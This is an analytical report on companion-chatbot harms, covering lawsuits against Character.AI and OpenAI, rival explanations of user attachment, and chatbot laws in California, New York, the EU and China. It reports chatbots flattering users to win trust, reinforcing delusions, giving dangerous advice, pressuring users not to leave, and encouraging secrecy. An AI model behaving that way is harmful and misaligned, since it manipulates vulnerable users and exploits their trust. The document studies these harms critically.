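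If Garcia's allegations are true, the harm required both the production of good feeling and a safety failure. Affection could explain why a boy kept returning to a chatbot and confided in it, but not why the app let a 14-year-old use it that way or why nothing interrupted the conversation when he was in danger. Both explanations apply to the message telling him to come home, because a loving character might well say that in a story, and a working crisis protocol would have stopped the story.

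The judge's distinction makes the safety failure much easier to bring to court, because a missing age check is plainly a defect in an app, while a company can defend a chatbot's affectionate words as expression. If other courts follow her reasoning, companies could owe damages for letting a child use their apps but nothing for the way their chatbots keep users attached.

### Eight states against OpenAI

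On 14 October 2026 eight US states, most of them with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their argument that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. The states say it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general accused the chatbot of "pretending to be their fake friend".

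OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for different ages, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards. In its statement, OpenAI did not respond to the charge that it made the chatbot agreeable to win trust. When Moen's summary appeared, no court had ruled on the states' claims.

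The argument about trust is close to the prediction that deference turns into flattery, and OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update gives it some support. But the parts of the complaint need different explanations. Agreeableness could explain why a chatbot confirms a delusion. Help with planning an attack is dangerous even from a chatbot with no manner at all, because the attacker wants the information. A model may give bad medical advice because it tells a patient what he hopes to hear, or because it has the facts wrong.

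Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a flattering model and a blunt one the same safeguards and the same dangerous requests. If both failed equally often, the states' account of trust would add little to an ordinary claim that the product was unsafe.

### Competition for attention

Some critics regard chatbots as the latest products to compete for people's attention. Video sites start the next episode automatically, and some businesses hide the button that cancels a subscription. These features, the more deceptive of which designers call dark patterns, don't require a friendly manner.

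This explanation therefore predicts that companies will also keep users with features that don't simulate feeling, such as a count of consecutive days visited or a cancel button three menus deep. The concept of affective labour predicts nothing about such features, though both explanations predict that chatbots will pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

The farewell experiment described earlier slightly favours the attention-based explanation, because the most effective message worked without much of a bond. A better test would put the same hint about "one more thing" in a pop-up on a news site. If the pop-up held readers as long as the hint held people talking to a companion, the companion's apparent personality would have added nothing, but if readers closed it at once, it would matter that somebody seemed to be speaking.

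### The comparison with gambling

A rival explanation likens the chatbot to a slot machine, which pays out unpredictably. Users stay because the next reply might be wonderful. In laboratory experiments, animals persist longest at a task when they cannot tell which attempt will bring the reward. This model predicts that uncertainty will hold users better than steady kindness, that some users will spend more to recover what they have lost, and that a few heavy users will supply much of the income. The concept of affective labour implies nothing about the timing of rewards.

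The comparison fits the woman who paid BIMOBIMO to make peace with a boyfriend who kept blocking her. It also fits people who want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, though the review of addiction research found no distinct behavioural addiction.

Chai's experiments fit poorly with the gambling explanation. Many companion apps have a button that replaces a reply with a new one, much like pulling a slot machine's lever again. If this gamble brought people back, replies that made them press the button less should have made them less likely to return. But when Chai chose replies that users would not want to replace, the gain in returning users was about twice the gain from choosing replies they would answer. People seem to have returned for replies they liked, although this doesn't rule out a gambling-like habit among the heaviest users.

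An experiment could give two groups the same total affection over a month, one at a steady rate and the other in unpredictable bursts. The gambling model predicts that the second group will find it harder to stop. If the groups stopped equally easily, the amount of affection would matter more than its timing.

### Mistaking the chatbot for a person

Others blame deception about what the chatbot is. On this account, people are harmed because they mistake a program for a person, or at least believe that it feels something for them. A clear and repeated notice about what the chatbot is should then remove most of the harm. If the harm instead comes from the feelings a chatbot produces, a notice should change much less, since people can have those feelings while knowing what they are talking to.

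Deception harms some people, including the customers of hidden operators, but most of the users described in earlier sections knew they were talking to software. Weizenbaum's secretary also knew this when she asked for privacy. Figueroa also describes experiments from the 1990s in which people treated two voices from one computer as two individuals, although they knew both came from a machine.

Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, explain why a notice may not be enough. People attribute human qualities to things involuntarily, and a language model's use of human language is enough to prompt this, even if nobody designed the model to seem human. Designers can't completely remove the impression, and a companion that didn't seem human at all would be of little use. The benefits and harms probably both increase the more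 human a companion seems.

A defender of the deception account could say that the relevant false belief is that the chatbot cares, which someone may believe even while knowing that it is a program. Teo and colleagues call a chatbot's performance of care "emulated empathy", and think that debate about emotional AI has focused too much on whether machines can recognise emotions. A notice saying "this is not a human" would not correct the belief that the chatbot cares, so a notice saying "this program does not care about you" would test the deception account more fairly, though companies are unlikely to volunteer to display one.

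Differences between state laws allow another test. New York requires companion apps to remind every user that they are not talking to a human, while California requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled. If most of the harm comes from deception about the chatbot's nature, adult users in New York should become less dependent than similar users in California. Researchers would have to account for other differences between the two states, and for companies that show the same notice everywhere.

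### What legislators have recognised

The earliest laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with deception and crises, which is good evidence of which harms legislators recognise. Because legislators respond to scandals and to what courts will accept, these laws are weak evidence of what causes the harms.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over several conversations. Operators must maintain a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue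 for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The California Legislature's analysis *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) says the bill is meant to address "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots". The final text does not prohibit manipulation. A companion chatbot could comply with it and still answer an adult's goodbye with an insult. A child who used one for twenty minutes at a time, six times a day, might never see the required reminder to take a break.

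New York General Business Law's *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2026) requires companion apps to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. *§ 1702. Notifications* (2026) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice appears at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if the conversation continues.

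The second law goes much further, but only for people under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including claims to have human emotions, simulated personal relationships, emotional appeals, flattery, unprompted questions about feelings, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. The law covers any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, so it applies to general assistants as well as companion apps. An operator can offer these features only after establishing that the user is an adult.

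Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), citing the governor's office, says the law prohibits "building emotional dependency". The bill doesn't use that phrase and instead prohibits conduct that might lead to dependence. This is easier to enforce, because an attorney general can find flattery in a transcript but would have to follow a child for months to establish dependence.

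Some of its rules could also prevent good replies. Operators may not use information about a child's health or personal life that the child gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This rule limits the kind of psychological profile Garcia described. Read literally, it also stops a chatbot from recalling on Tuesday that a girl talked about hurting herself on Monday. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says the broad wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

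Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and protects adults too. It prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

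Those conditions are hard to apply to a companion. Ten extra minutes of chat after a goodbye are not significant harm, and a user can come to depend on a chatbot without any single decision marking the change. Teo and colleagues argue that the Act's treatment of time, intention and relationships suits companions poorly, because some vulnerabilities arise only through the conversations. A healthy adult, for example, may belong to no vulnerable group when he downloads the app. However, the Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, and the prohibition covers manipulative techniques that have a distorting effect even if that was not their objective. A court could therefore read the prohibition more broadly than its critics expect.

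China's internet regulator came closest to naming dependence itself. Its December 2025 draft rules on human-like interactive AI barred providers from having the design goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. The draft also required providers to intervene when users showed signs of addiction, suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use, and let people leave a companion service without obstruction. The rule about leaving is the most practical of these because it applies to what a chatbot does, whereas a company that rewards longer conversations can truthfully say that dependence was never its goal.

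| Law or draft | Deception | Manipulative conduct | Time spent | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Notice if people would be misled, and for all known minors | No rule | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | No rule |
| New York, first law | Notice for all users | No rule | No limit, though the notice recurs every three hours | No rule |
| New York, second law (minors) | No claims to be human or to feel | No flattery, emotional appeals or encouragement of secrecy | Engagement may not override safety guardrails | No simulated relationships |
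| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Prohibited if it distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | Prohibited on the same conditions | No rule | Covered only if those conditions apply |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Notice that the user is talking to AI | No emotional manipulation | Reminder after two hours | Not allowed as a design goal; intervention required |

California's and New York's laws both include protections against self-harm, a harm that the concept of affective labour doesn't predict. Both states also largely exempt chatbots that only provide customer service, although Hardt and Negri's definition puts a service chatbot's apology in the same category as a companion's declaration of love. Legislators evidently saw much less danger in the apology. New York's exemption under the second law applies only if the chatbot cannot discuss anything else, which is sensible because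 a shop's assistant built on a general model could otherwise become somebody's confidant.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced in a statement that it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department. The chatbot appears among users' contacts. Figueroa cites the statement as a sign of growing unease about chatbots that imitate intimacy.

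In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children, how they developed and approved characters, and how they made money from users' engagement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) found that most of that year's bills focused on transparency, safety protocols and young people. The FTC's question about money goes further than those bills, because an app can display every required notice and still earn more from users who cannot leave. But the orders only request information and don't establish that any company broke the law.

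### Who profits from sociability

Hardt and Negri used the concept of affective labour to explain who profits from people's sociability, not whether products are safe. Its failure to predict that a chatbot might reply badly to a suicidal user limits where it is useful, but is only a weak objection to it.

The rival explanations often leave out profit. Deception could wrong a user even if nobody profited from it. The gambling model explains why a player stays but not where the machine's charm came from. Critics of the attention economy do discuss profit, but they usually treat users as people whose time a company takes. An account based on attention alone misses that Character.AI's users also wrote millions of the characters that other people came to talk to.

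Character.AI's history shows why the question matters and is hard to answer. According to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal under which the founders and dozens of other employees left for Google. Two years later Character.AI was bankrupt, and Disney's opening bid was less than a hundredth of that sum.

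A defender of the concept could say that people with a stake in the company made money from a community whose members wrote most of its characters without pay. But Google also wanted the founders' engineering skills, and we can't tell from the price how much it was paying for the users' work.

Teo and colleagues propose the term "intimacy capitalism" for the study of how firms monetise, shape and potentially exploit intimate relations. They distinguish it from surveillance capitalism, which concerns the extraction of data. Their proposal suggests that legal scholars need an account of profit as well as accounts of deception and design. Hardt and Negri's concept of affective labour can supply part of that account, but a regulator would still have to decide which ways of earning money from affection to prohibit.
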